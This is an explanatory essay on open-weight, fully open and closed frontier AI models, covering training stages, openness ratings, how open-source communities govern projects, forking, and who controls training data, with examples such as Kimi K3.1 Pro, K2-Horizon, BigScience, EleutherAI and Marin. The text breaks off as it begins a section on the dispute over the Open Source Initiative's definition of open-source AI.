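# Open and closed development of frontier AI: who controls the data, computing power and knowledge

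## What is released and what is withheld with an AI model

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, while others let people use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Published weights do not reveal how the developer produced them, and most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of their know-how.

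Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of their own data, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A hospital with enough hardware could run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own records and keep using it if Moonshot went out of business. But the hospital could not find out which texts the model was trained on. Before release, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without this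 precaution, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Someone who thinks Moonshot removed too much or too little can fine-tune the model, but cannot inspect what was removed or make a different selection. For Kimi K3, the earlier model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, the company described how it had collected the data but did not publish it, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

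### How a developer makes a model

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's development from beginning to end. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is one that does. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), covers six language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights, and gives a fair idea of what other developers leave out.

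The work starts with collecting and filtering data. The K2 team gathered web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, court documents and computer code. Its software removed duplicates and personal information, and automatic classifiers sorted 7.75 billion web documents into five grades of quality. The team also had other models write new text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, until about 10 trillion tokens of the training material were synthetic (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then had to decide how much of each kind of data to use. The team projected that the mix that did best in trials on small models would be the worst of three candidates for a model about twenty times larger, although the projected gap between best and worst was only about two points on the benchmark average. Developers normally withhold both the training text this stage produces and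 the many decisions about what belongs in it.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens. When the prediction error suddenly jumped, software restarted the training from a checkpoint, a saved earlier copy of the model. Forty times, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint. In one case, the software restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and training got past the problem only after a rollback to an older one. Pre-training produces a base model, the checkpoints and a log of everything that went wrong. A developer of an open-weight model may publish the base model, but the company usually keeps the checkpoints and logs, which contain much of the knowledge of how to get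 through such a run.

A base model continues text well but does not behave like an assistant until post-training shapes its skills and conduct. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers from 14 open language-model projects and list the usual ingredients: example answers for the model to imitate, human judgements about which outputs are better, and measures against harmful outputs. The K2 team relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training favours whatever succeeded. The team trained five specialist models this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, then merged them into a single model and used further examples to fix the remaining gaps. Post-training produces the finished weights, but developers differ over whether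 to release the examples, ratings and scoring programs behind them, more than they do over pre-training materials. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide from the European Open Source AI Index, notes that fine-tuning data are often public where the base model's data remain proprietary.

Developers evaluate a model throughout the process and usually publish scores, but outsiders often cannot check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found that many gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being capable, and only someone with the training data can rule this out.

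The last stage is hosting, which means running the model on servers so that people can use it. The host of a closed model can see what users ask, refuse requests, and change or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone with the necessary hardware can host the model, and Mint notes that the developer then has trouble tracking use or applying safeguards. But the largest models need far more than a single consumer computer can handle. The full weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, and a heavily compressed version still needs about 1.4, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Many users of the largest downloadable models will therefore continue to rely on other people's servers.

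### From closed to fully open

A closed model's weights stay with its developer, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though its developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code and training records, so others can train a comparable model from scratch and make whatever changes they want.

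OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now in version 6.2, is closed, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, and K2-Horizon is fully open. The news.at article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* contrasts Moonshot's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer their strongest models only through their own services. In the table, the Kimi entries below the first row describe what Moonshot published with Kimi K3, the base of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

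| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | K2-Horizon (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI keeps them | Free to download | Free to download |
| Training data | OpenAI keeps them | Moonshot keeps them but describes how it collected them | 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, plus programs for regenerating the later data |
| Code | OpenAI keeps it | Parts of the infrastructure | Code for training, evaluation and infrastructure |
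| Training records | OpenAI keeps them | A technical report | A technical report, 380 checkpoints and logs of 58 training runs |

Moonshot released useful infrastructure along with the weights of its Kimi K3 model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast code for parts of the model's computation, a library for spreading the work over many processors and tools for running AI agents. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous generation partly to refined training and data recipes. People who download the model benefit from those recipes but do not get the data needed to repeat them.

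Even a fully open model has some parts that are not public. The K2 team published K2-Horizon's pre-training data, but for the later stages it published the programs that generate the data, and running them again would probably produce similar but not identical data. Many of the synthetic mathematics solutions came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, open-weight models whose developers have not published the training data, so the knowledge K2-Horizon gained from those solutions cannot be traced back beyond the two models.

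The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores these differences on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, split between access to the weights and the terms of the licence, and up to 12 for transparency about data, methods and code. The total out of 18 is then converted to the 100-point scale. A model whose weights are released under an unrestricted licence, with nothing else disclosed, would earn 6 points, or a score of 33. K2-V2, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, has 16 points, or a score of 89, as do Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss model Apertus. All three lose points only on the licensing of their data. OpenAI's older closed models o3 and GPT-5 nano score 6 out of 100. Adding the points together hides some differences, because a generous licence can offset missing data in the score but can't replace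 that data for someone trying to rebuild the model.

Companies that publish weights are not consistently more open about other information than companies that don't. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 out of 100 for transparency, below the average of about 40 for all 13 companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Part of the gap may reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Those that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, while the researchers had to collect the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Among closed developers, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency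 Index*.

### Why "open source" fits software better than models

Programmers write software as source code, and a compiler translates it into a program that runs. Anyone with the source can read what the program does, change a line and compile it again, often in minutes on an ordinary computer. Publishing the source therefore gives others practically everything the makers had.

According to a 2024 article on the site All Things Open, training data are an imperfect counterpart to source code because code gives explicit instructions, whereas data influence a model through patterns. The model learns its weights from the data, without anyone writing them. The weights resemble a compiled program in that a person cannot read them to find out why the model behaves as it does, but they also resemble source code because fine-tuning changes them directly and usefully. Retraining the model from scratch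 requires the data, the training code and enough computing power.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The developer must also provide the weights, the complete code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may describe the data instead of publishing them, though this rule remains in dispute. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence alone would prevent it from meeting the definition. Metro Libre reports that a company with more than 20 million dollars in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer the model to others as a service.

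Critics call it openwashing when a company markets a system as open but withholds what others would need to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) says such marketing is meant to influence policymakers and regulators as well as consumers. It cites Llama 2, which Meta released with its weights and architecture, but which neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative recognises as open source. Loose use of the term is not always deceptive. Much of the press calls models open-source out of habit even when their training data is unpublished, as Yicai Global does in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. This still blurs the distinction between a model people can modify and one they can rebuild.

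### Who makes frontier models

Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. US companies make most of the closed ones, and Chinese companies make most of the open-weight ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek as the three leading open-weight models, while the leading closed models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The leading models have since changed, but the pattern has held. The benchmark table for K3.1 Pro that IT之家 reprinted compares it with three closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. By late November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models trail the best closed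 ones by a matter of months.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025. Fully open models come mostly from universities and research institutes, and they are smaller. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, over seven times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. The K2 team reports that its largest model came first or second on most agentic and coding tests against four open-weight rivals of about the same date, but did less well on expert-level science. The four rivals did not include Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro.

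Hugging Face hosts almost two million models. According to research that Linåker and colleagues cite, 1% of them account for 99% of downloads. A small number of developers therefore decide what the most widely used models learn from and how they behave on release, and a very large number of people adapt those models.

Some of those people work in open-source communities, which have long run shared software projects that their members can copy and rebuild. With most open-weight models, members can copy the weights but cannot rebuild the model. Can these communities govern such a model, settling questions of safety, consent and accountability? And does the answer count for or against restricting the release of weights?

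## How open-source communities govern themselves

A group governs a project if it can decide what happens to it, monitor whether people comply, and enforce its decisions when they don't. Access is the ability to obtain and use something, and ownership is a legal right over it. A programmer who downloads a free software library has access to it but no say in the next version. A volunteer who wrote half the library's code may own the copyright in that code but still cannot stop the maintainers, the people who approve changes, from removing it.

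When Meta released Llama 3 8B as an open-weight model in 2024, it lost some control over the model, but no community gained that control. Meta decided who could download the weights. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), a study of the model's discussion pages on Hugging Face, describes the terms. Applicants had to accept Meta's licence and give personal details, companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model commercially, and any fine-tuned version had to carry "Llama 3" in its name. Many users complained that Meta had turned them down, and some directed others to re-uploaded copies of the weights, so Meta could not enforce its decisions about access. The people sharing these copies could each decide what to do with their own copy, but they had no say in how Meta trained the model or what others did with it.

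### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can complain and try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Both act as checks on the organisation's leaders, who have more reason to listen to people who could credibly leave. But when leaving is very easy, those who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved it.

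In an open-source software project, voice means reporting a fault, proposing a change, arguing for it in public or sitting on a steering committee. Exit may just mean using something else, but it can also mean forking, which is copying the project and carrying it on independently. Unlike employees who resign and leave the firm's machinery behind, programmers who fork a project take an exact working copy with them. Maintainers therefore stay in charge only as long as enough contributors prefer them to a copy under other management. The possibility of a fork gives contributors some leverage even when nobody acts on it. Forks rarely take most of a community with them, since somebody must then do all the maintenance, but Choksi and colleagues mention LibreOffice, a fork of the office suite OpenOffice to which the community moved wholesale.

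### Ostrom's conditions for a shared resource

Voice and exit explain what restrains leaders better than they explain how a group looks after something together over many years. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed jointly, some for centuries, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates these conditions and applies them to AI. The table's right-hand column gives an example of how a software project might meet each condition.

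| Ostrom's condition | How a software project might meet it |
|---|---|
| It is clear what the group shares and who belongs to the group | The project keeps a public list of who may approve changes |
| Rules suit local circumstances, and what members take is in keeping with what they put in | Companies that rely on the software pay for part of its upkeep |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Contributors debate and vote on the release policy |
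| Monitors answer to the members or are members themselves | A public log records every change and who approved it |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | A rule-breaker gets a warning, then a suspension, then expulsion |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A small committee hears complaints |
| Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules | A foundation holds the project's name and signs contracts |
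| Large systems consist of smaller groups inside bigger ones | Each component has its own maintainers, and a council decides what affects them all |

As with Hardin's pasture, anyone may take published weights and no group sets the rules, but copying does not use them up. Garrido-Merchán argues that the conditions apply anyway, because the work needed to support a model is in short supply. That work includes cleaning and documenting the data, hosting the files and recording where everything came from.

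This is a fair argument about upkeep, but it helps less with safety. A farmer who takes too much water harms other farmers in the same group, who have good reason to keep watch and can shut off the water. Someone who misuses a downloaded model mostly harms strangers, and the community can ban that person from its forum but can't disable the copy on their computer.

### Forking a library and forking a model

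Suppose a small company maintains a free library that hospitals use to read medical scans, and it decides that the next version will send usage statistics to the company's servers. Several hospital programmers object in the project's public discussion and submit a version without the reporting, which the company rejects. So they fork the library, copying the code and its full history. They find and delete the lines that send the statistics, compile the result and run the tests, which might take an afternoon. They then publish the library under a new name and ask other hospitals to switch. This is harder, because the new group must keep up with security fixes for years, and the fork may fail for lack of volunteers. But the programmers have a library without the reporting from the first day, and the possibility of a fork gives the company a reason to compromise beforehand.

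Now suppose that members of a support forum for people with a rare illness suspect that a company pre-trained an open-weight model on their posts, and they want a version trained without them. They can complain, but the company chose its data many months earlier and has published no list of its sources, so the members cannot confirm that their posts were included. They can copy the weights as easily as the programmers copied the library, but the fork fails because no part of the file corresponds to the forum, so there is nothing specific to delete. Pre-training adjusted the same billions of weights for one text after another, which mixed the effect of the posts with the effect of everything else. To get a model that was not trained on the posts, someone would have to run pre-training again without them.

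The members could fine-tune their copy to refuse questions about the forum. This would change that copy's answers, but it would not undo the company's choice, and someone else's fine-tuning might remove the refusals. Retraining is seldom possible because most developers withhold the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. With a fully open model such as K2-Horizon, the members could check whether the pre-training data included their posts and remove them, but few groups can afford the computing power to train the model again.

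The best objection to the claim that forking fails is that many groups do adapt open-weight models to their needs. Linåker and colleagues describe several. The technology arm of a Thai bank built its Typhoon models on open-weight models from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google because it wanted a model that understood Thai culture. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a set of post-training examples, and within three months outsiders had used it to post-train more than 130 models. These groups replaced some of the original developers' decisions with their own, but they could mostly replace only those made in post-training, which affect the model's manner, its refusals and its skill at particular tasks. A group can also make up for some gaps in pre-training, for example by training the model further on a language the developer neglected, but removing something the model has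 already learned is much harder. When the next base model comes out, the group has to start again from the developer's new choices.

### Who gets a say, and when

If people who object to how a model was pre-trained cannot fix this by forking the model, they have to influence the developer's choices before training starts. Linåker and colleagues asked developers of open models how much outsiders can influence those choices. They started with a list of 250 heavily downloaded text models on Hugging Face, then added some community-driven projects they already knew about because the list had none. The final sample was 14 projects and 17 interviewees from North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Interviews usually lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and one researcher sorted each transcript by theme before a second checked the result. The study is a good guide to the range of arrangements but not to how common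 each is. All the interviewees were developers, who may think their projects more welcoming than outsiders do.

The researchers found five forms of organisation. In company-led projects such as Meta's Llama, employees make the decisions and users can send requests, which the company may ignore. Some research institutes work similarly. AI Singapore runs the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from a university, and most outside contributions require a contract. Other projects involve several institutions. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German organisations, and the grant agreement specified what each would do.

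The remaining forms are grassroots projects backed by a non-profit or a company. They involve far more people, though mostly in tasks other than training. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active members on Discord and 3,500 who mainly read along. Members built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic language, while the founders made the critical decisions about training. The SpeakLeash interviewee thought involving 300 people in training would be inefficient. Aya, a project of Cohere's non-profit arm, drew over 3,000 contributors to cover 101 languages. Contributors could choose how much to do and take on leading roles, but Cohere's team set the structure and the deadlines.

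Outsiders' role depends even more on the stage of development than on how the project is organised. Before and during pre-training, developers work with a few chosen partners. A developer at the Allen Institute for AI explained that the team has to plan any collaboration before work starts, because collaborating changes which experiments they run. Outsiders can supply data at this stage, and speakers of neglected languages often do, but few have the expertise to work on the training itself. Post-training is mostly internal too, though the team behind SmolLM, a small model from Hugging Face, gave some start-ups an unfinished version and used their comments to improve the final one. After release, anyone can fine-tune the model, test it or report problems.

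Open-source software projects tend to stay about equally open throughout development, whereas AI models are most open to outsiders after the developer has made the choices that a fork cannot reverse.

Linåker and colleagues were struck by how little the developers said about safety, apart from questions of copyright and data licensing. This does not prove that the projects neglected safety, because the interviews were about collaboration, motives and governance. But it suggests that these developers did not think of safety as something for contributors to decide together.

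### Communities that move on

People who gather around a model after its release could still develop rules and choose maintainers if they stayed long enough. To test whether they do, Choksi and colleagues collected data on all public Hugging Face models from May 2022 to December 2024, including the comments and proposed changes on each model's page. Of 1,122,334 models, only 94,997 (8.5%) had attracted any comments or proposed changes. Activity on those models lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

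The researchers then compared weekly activity across models with at least 100 days of activity, counting from each model's first comment. Activity peaked early, dropped steeply during roughly the first 50 days and stayed low. For models with ten or more contributors, they also measured how steadily participation fell, using a statistic that runs from −1 for constant decline to 1 for constant growth. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, so participation declined even in popular models, whereas popular software projects generally last longer than others.

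The people were still interested in open models but had moved to newer ones. The whole site had 769% more comments in the last three months of the data than in the first three. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple computers, gathered around each new release, often to get help with technical problems, and left when the next one appeared. The researchers call such communities nomadic and compare the pattern to a software project going through a hostile fork every 50 days.

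Hirschman's point about easy exit applies here. Moving a large program to a new software framework can take longer than its programmers spent using the old one, so they have good reason to stay and argue. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often replace it with another in an hour. Losing users affects a model's developers, but they cannot tell from falling downloads that people disliked the training data. People who fork a model in protest may find that most users have already left the original. Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking will probably never give people the leverage over models that it gives them over software.

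Their figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers did not make the same count for software, where many public projects also attract nobody. They also looked only at discussions on Hugging Face, while much of the conversation about open models takes place on Discord and Reddit. A community that moves from model to model could in principle keep its own rules and remember which developers behaved well. But it would govern only itself and would still have no say over how anyone trains a model.

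A few models held people's attention, and the researchers examined some of these more closely. One was Geneformer, which biologists use to study gene activity. Its makers had published the training process and allowed any use. People outside the team contributed technical improvements, and the maintainer answered every question about data and replication that the researchers quote. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, has an equally permissive licence, but OpenAI has not published its training data or training code. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper's page, mostly to help people with technical problems. The comparison suggests that publishing the training process helps sustain a community, but Geneformer also serves a profession whose members already share methods and research questions.

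### BigScience, EleutherAI and Marin

Some projects have let outsiders take part before training was over. For example, BigScience, which released the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022, brought together more than 1,000 people from 66 countries. Its organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations, then opened the project to anyone. Working groups took on separate questions, such as what kind of model to build and how to use the hardware. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, provided the computing power, with support from the government.

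Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM as strong on three of Ostrom's conditions: boundaries, monitoring and collective choice. The rating for collective choice seems generous given what Linåker and colleagues heard. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, and had between 12 and 45 people working on it full time. Only its staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief science officer had the final say. Volunteers had a real voice in the working groups but could not overrule the company. Even so, an interviewee from EleutherAI, another project, thought BigScience had relied too much on committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromise instead of agreement.

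EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on Discord, using computing power that Google provided free. Cloud companies later gave it money and hardware, and in 2023 it became a non-profit with full-time staff. Who makes its decisions depends on what is at stake. Thousands of people rely on its software for testing models, and dozens use its training library in their products. The core team takes suggestions about these tools but makes the decisions itself, so that changes do not break other people's work. Where a mistake would do little damage, volunteers can start and run their own projects in EleutherAI's Discord channels. If the staff like a proposed project but have no time for it, they may ask the person who proposed it to lead it.

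Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, goes furthest in letting people watch its work. It invites anyone who shares its aims to take part, and the team records all its experiments, including the mistakes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its largest model has 535 billion weights. Hall (2026) explains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team published the design, the data and a prediction of the model's final error, and let anyone follow the training live. Pre-training ended on 5 November 2026. Four days later, Dial (2026) set out the experiments and judgement calls behind the design in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. Someone who disagrees with a choice can therefore learn about it and the reasons for it while there may still be time to change it.

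A small staff makes the decisions. Hall credits Larry Dial with leading the work on the design and the training method, and Will Held with finding most of the data and running the experiments that determined the mix. Marin had one full-time worker before it joined Open Athena, a non-profit, in 2025, and had ten a year later. All of its full-time engineers are now Open Athena employees, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report from another effort to build open AI, describes Marin's models as mainly Open Athena's work, with contributions from the community.

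Google supplied the chips for Marin's early models (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power for the 535-billion-weight model through their foundation. All three projects depended on someone else's machines. A donor can have influence without choosing the training data, because it can decline to support the next model.

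Marin would be the easiest of the three to fork if people disagreed with a choice made in pre-training, because the team publishes its code, data recipe and training checkpoints. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a smaller Marin model released in October 2026, is public. A group that disliked the data mix could change it and retrain the model if it found its own donor. But Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, so people who want the strongest model they can download will choose one that Marin's contributors didn't help make.

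### When a community wants to keep a secret

In 2023, a forum post on open-source AI suggested that EleutherAI's founders had changed their minds about openness when two of them started Conjecture, an AI safety company. One of the two, who had led EleutherAI, replied that the group had never believed in releasing everything. The co-founder said it released particular models for particular reasons, would not release anything that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries because it thought publishing them could be dangerous. Conjecture, the co-founder added, was stricter still and could keep secrets in ways that a community of volunteers could not.

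A company can choose whom it hires, bind them by contract and limit who sees what. A volunteer project attracts people by showing them its work, and many take part under unverified names. To keep a discovery secret, such a project has to confine it to a few trusted members. The others then have no voice in the decision and cannot monitor it or judge whether the secrecy is justified. Ostrom's conditions call for monitors who answer to the members, but here the members do not know what there is to monitor. Outsiders have only the co-founder's word that EleutherAI withheld anything, or that it was right to.

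Another commenter objected to the post's advice that open-source developers should favour structured access, in which a developer keeps the weights and lets approved people use or study the model under set conditions. The commenter correctly pointed out that the Open Source Initiative's rules forbid this. Its definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to discriminate against particular people or uses, and its definition of open-source AI requires that people be able to use a system without asking permission. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses, so the model does not count as open source under these rules.

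However, the rules apply only to what a project releases and do not require it to release anything. EleutherAI could withhold a dangerous finding from everyone and remain an open-source project in good standing, but not if it shared the finding only with people it trusted. Sharing it that way might have been more useful, since safety researchers could then have studied it. The commenter thought the post should instead recommend things that open-source developers would be willing to do and good at, such as using AI to help institutions withstand its misuse.

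Withholding worked for EleutherAI because it acted before release. It could no longer withhold the models it had already published. In 2022 someone fine-tuned one of them, GPT-J, on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to write thousands of new posts there. Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, but copies of the weights remained available elsewhere.

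## Control over training data

Developers use three kinds of data to make and improve a model. Pre-training corpora are the huge text collections from which a model learns language and most of its facts. Post-training data include example answers, people's ratings of answers, and practice tasks with programs that score each attempt. Usage records contain what people asked a released model and what they did with its answers. A developer can publish a model's weights without releasing any of this data. An outsider who wants the data faces different obstacles with each kind.

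### Who holds the data

Pre-training corpora consist largely of text that anyone could once read on the web. The developer's contribution is choosing which sites to copy, which pages to discard and how much of each kind of text to use. Developers used to share more of this work. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk with Kasia Odrozek, Baack gave the example of the Pile, an open corpus that EleutherAI built to replicate the data behind OpenAI's GPT-3. Odrozek said that developers now rarely share large corpora because of legal risk and competition.

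Copyright law can prevent developers from publishing data that they may lawfully train on. The European Union's exception for text and data mining, for example, allows developers to train on copyrighted material but gives them no right to redistribute it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Keeping the data secret also protects developers from complaints, since copyright owners have trouble objecting to a use they do not know about.

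Newcomers now have a harder time collecting the web text that established developers gathered earlier. Many websites block crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, and others have moved behind paywalls. Some sell access, as Reddit did to Google in 2024. A company that copied much of the web years ago still has its copy, while a volunteer group starting now has to get permission, pay for access or do without the text. Without access to a developer's corpus, outsiders cannot check whether it contains a particular text or train a comparable model on a different selection from it.

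Post-training data are expensive because somebody has to produce them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of areas, with a shared system for checking task quality. People who download the weights benefit from this training, but the weights do not show which attempts the scoring programs rewarded. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a model refuses a question because of a deliberate rule or because of the raters' preferences, and cannot repeat the training with different raters.

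Outsiders can get around this obstacle more easily than the others, because they can write their own examples or have another model write them, a form of distillation. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Some developers forbid this. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

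Whoever hosts a model can keep records of its use. Tan and colleagues are especially concerned about coding agents, which write and test software on a programmer's instructions. A company's cheap subscriptions generally work only through its own tool, and connecting an open-source tool to the same model can cost several times more. The company's tool captures the programmer's requests, corrections, error messages and code. Volunteers who use it to write free software are therefore showing a closed developer how skilled programmers work, and they have no clear way to get these records deleted.

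The records of how people use an open-weight model are scattered among many hosts, who seldom share them, so the model's developer learns less about its failures than the developer of a closed model would. This scattering is sometimes desirable, since a hospital may run its own copy to keep patients' questions within the hospital. But it also means that nobody, including a community that wants to monitor the model, sees the overall pattern of mistakes and misuse.

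### What developers decide when they choose data

Odrozek calls every AI dataset a system of governance, because somebody decides what to include, what to filter out and who makes those decisions. These choices largely settle several questions that communities care about.

People who posted advice on a forum ten years ago did not agree to their posts being used to train a commercial product, and the developer decides whether that lack of consent matters before they hear about it. Consent can also come with conditions. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of patients who agree to the use of their records in developing medical AI but not to their publication. To respect such conditions, the developer has to record each text's provenance, meaning where it came from and on what terms. Provenance records also help later users check for copyright problems and for poisoned data, which an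 attacker has planted to make a model misbehave. A developer that did not keep these records while collecting the text will struggle to reconstruct them for billions of documents.

The choice of text also determines which languages a model handles well. Most successful language models have focused on English and a few other languages with plenty of text, according to Tan and colleagues. Teams in France, Finland, Sweden and Norway responded by training their own models, including CroissantLLM, Poro, GPT-SW3 and NorMistral. Fine-tuning can improve how a model handles a neglected language, but the team doing it still has to find the text that the original developer left out.

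Developers also decide how much dangerous material to leave in the training data. Tan and colleagues argue that much of what determines a model's safety is fixed before its weights are released, because developers make critical choices when they select data.

Publishing a corpus lets others see these choices but gives them no part in making them. Odrozek described a different approach, the Mozilla Data Collective, where the people who provide data decide who may use it, for what purpose and on what terms. This control reduces openness, because data that carries such conditions cannot go into a corpus that anyone may copy and use. Odrozek accepted that this sounds contradictory for an open-source project, but argued that unrestricted openness can amount to exploitation when one side is much more powerful. The argument is convincing for a small language community whose recordings a large company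 could otherwise turn into a product without asking. But restricting the data makes it harder for outsiders to check the resulting model, unless the community gives some of them access.

### An author asks for a book to be removed

Suppose a novelist notices that Kimi K3.1 Pro can describe the plot of her out-of-print novel in detail, and she wants the book removed from the training data. She first has to show that Moonshot used it, and Moonshot has published no training corpus for her to search. The model's description of the plot proves little, since it could come from reviews. Long passages repeated word for word would be better evidence, but a model may have been trained on a book without being able to reproduce it.

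If Moonshot confirmed that it had used the novel and agreed to delete it from its training data, the deletion would affect only later models. The weights of K3.1 Pro would stay the same, and thousands of people might already have copies of them. Companies that host the model could block answers that quote the book, but the novelist would have to persuade each company, and she could do nothing about copies on private machines.

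She could search the pre-training data published for K2-Horizon, the fully open model from Abu Dhabi, or more realistically use a search tool built by somebody else. If she found the novel, the surrounding records might show which website it came from. She could then complain to that website, the K2 team and anyone else who used the same source. The team could delete the book from its published corpus, and another group could train a model without it. But the existing weights would still reflect the novel, and anyone who had already downloaded the corpus would still have the text.

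The Pile's host also stopped distributing the corpus after a takedown request alleging copyright violation, though copies still circulated through file-sharing networks. EleutherAI had already trained its Pythia models on the Pile. The takedown did not change their weights, but it made the models less open because an official source for their training data was gone. EleutherAI had exposed itself to the complaint by publishing what it used. A developer that kept its data secret might have trained on the same books and received no complaint until a court ordered it to disclose them.

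If a novelist's book was used to train a fully open model, she has evidence of this and someone to complain to, which she lacks with most open-weight models. She has no quick way to remove the book from the weights of either kind of model. Each successful complaint against an open corpus also gives other developers a reason to keep their training data private.

### The dispute over the definition of open-source AI

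In 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had to decide whether a model could count as open source if its developer described the training data without publishing it. The dispute matters because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some obligations, which gives companies a reason to want the label.

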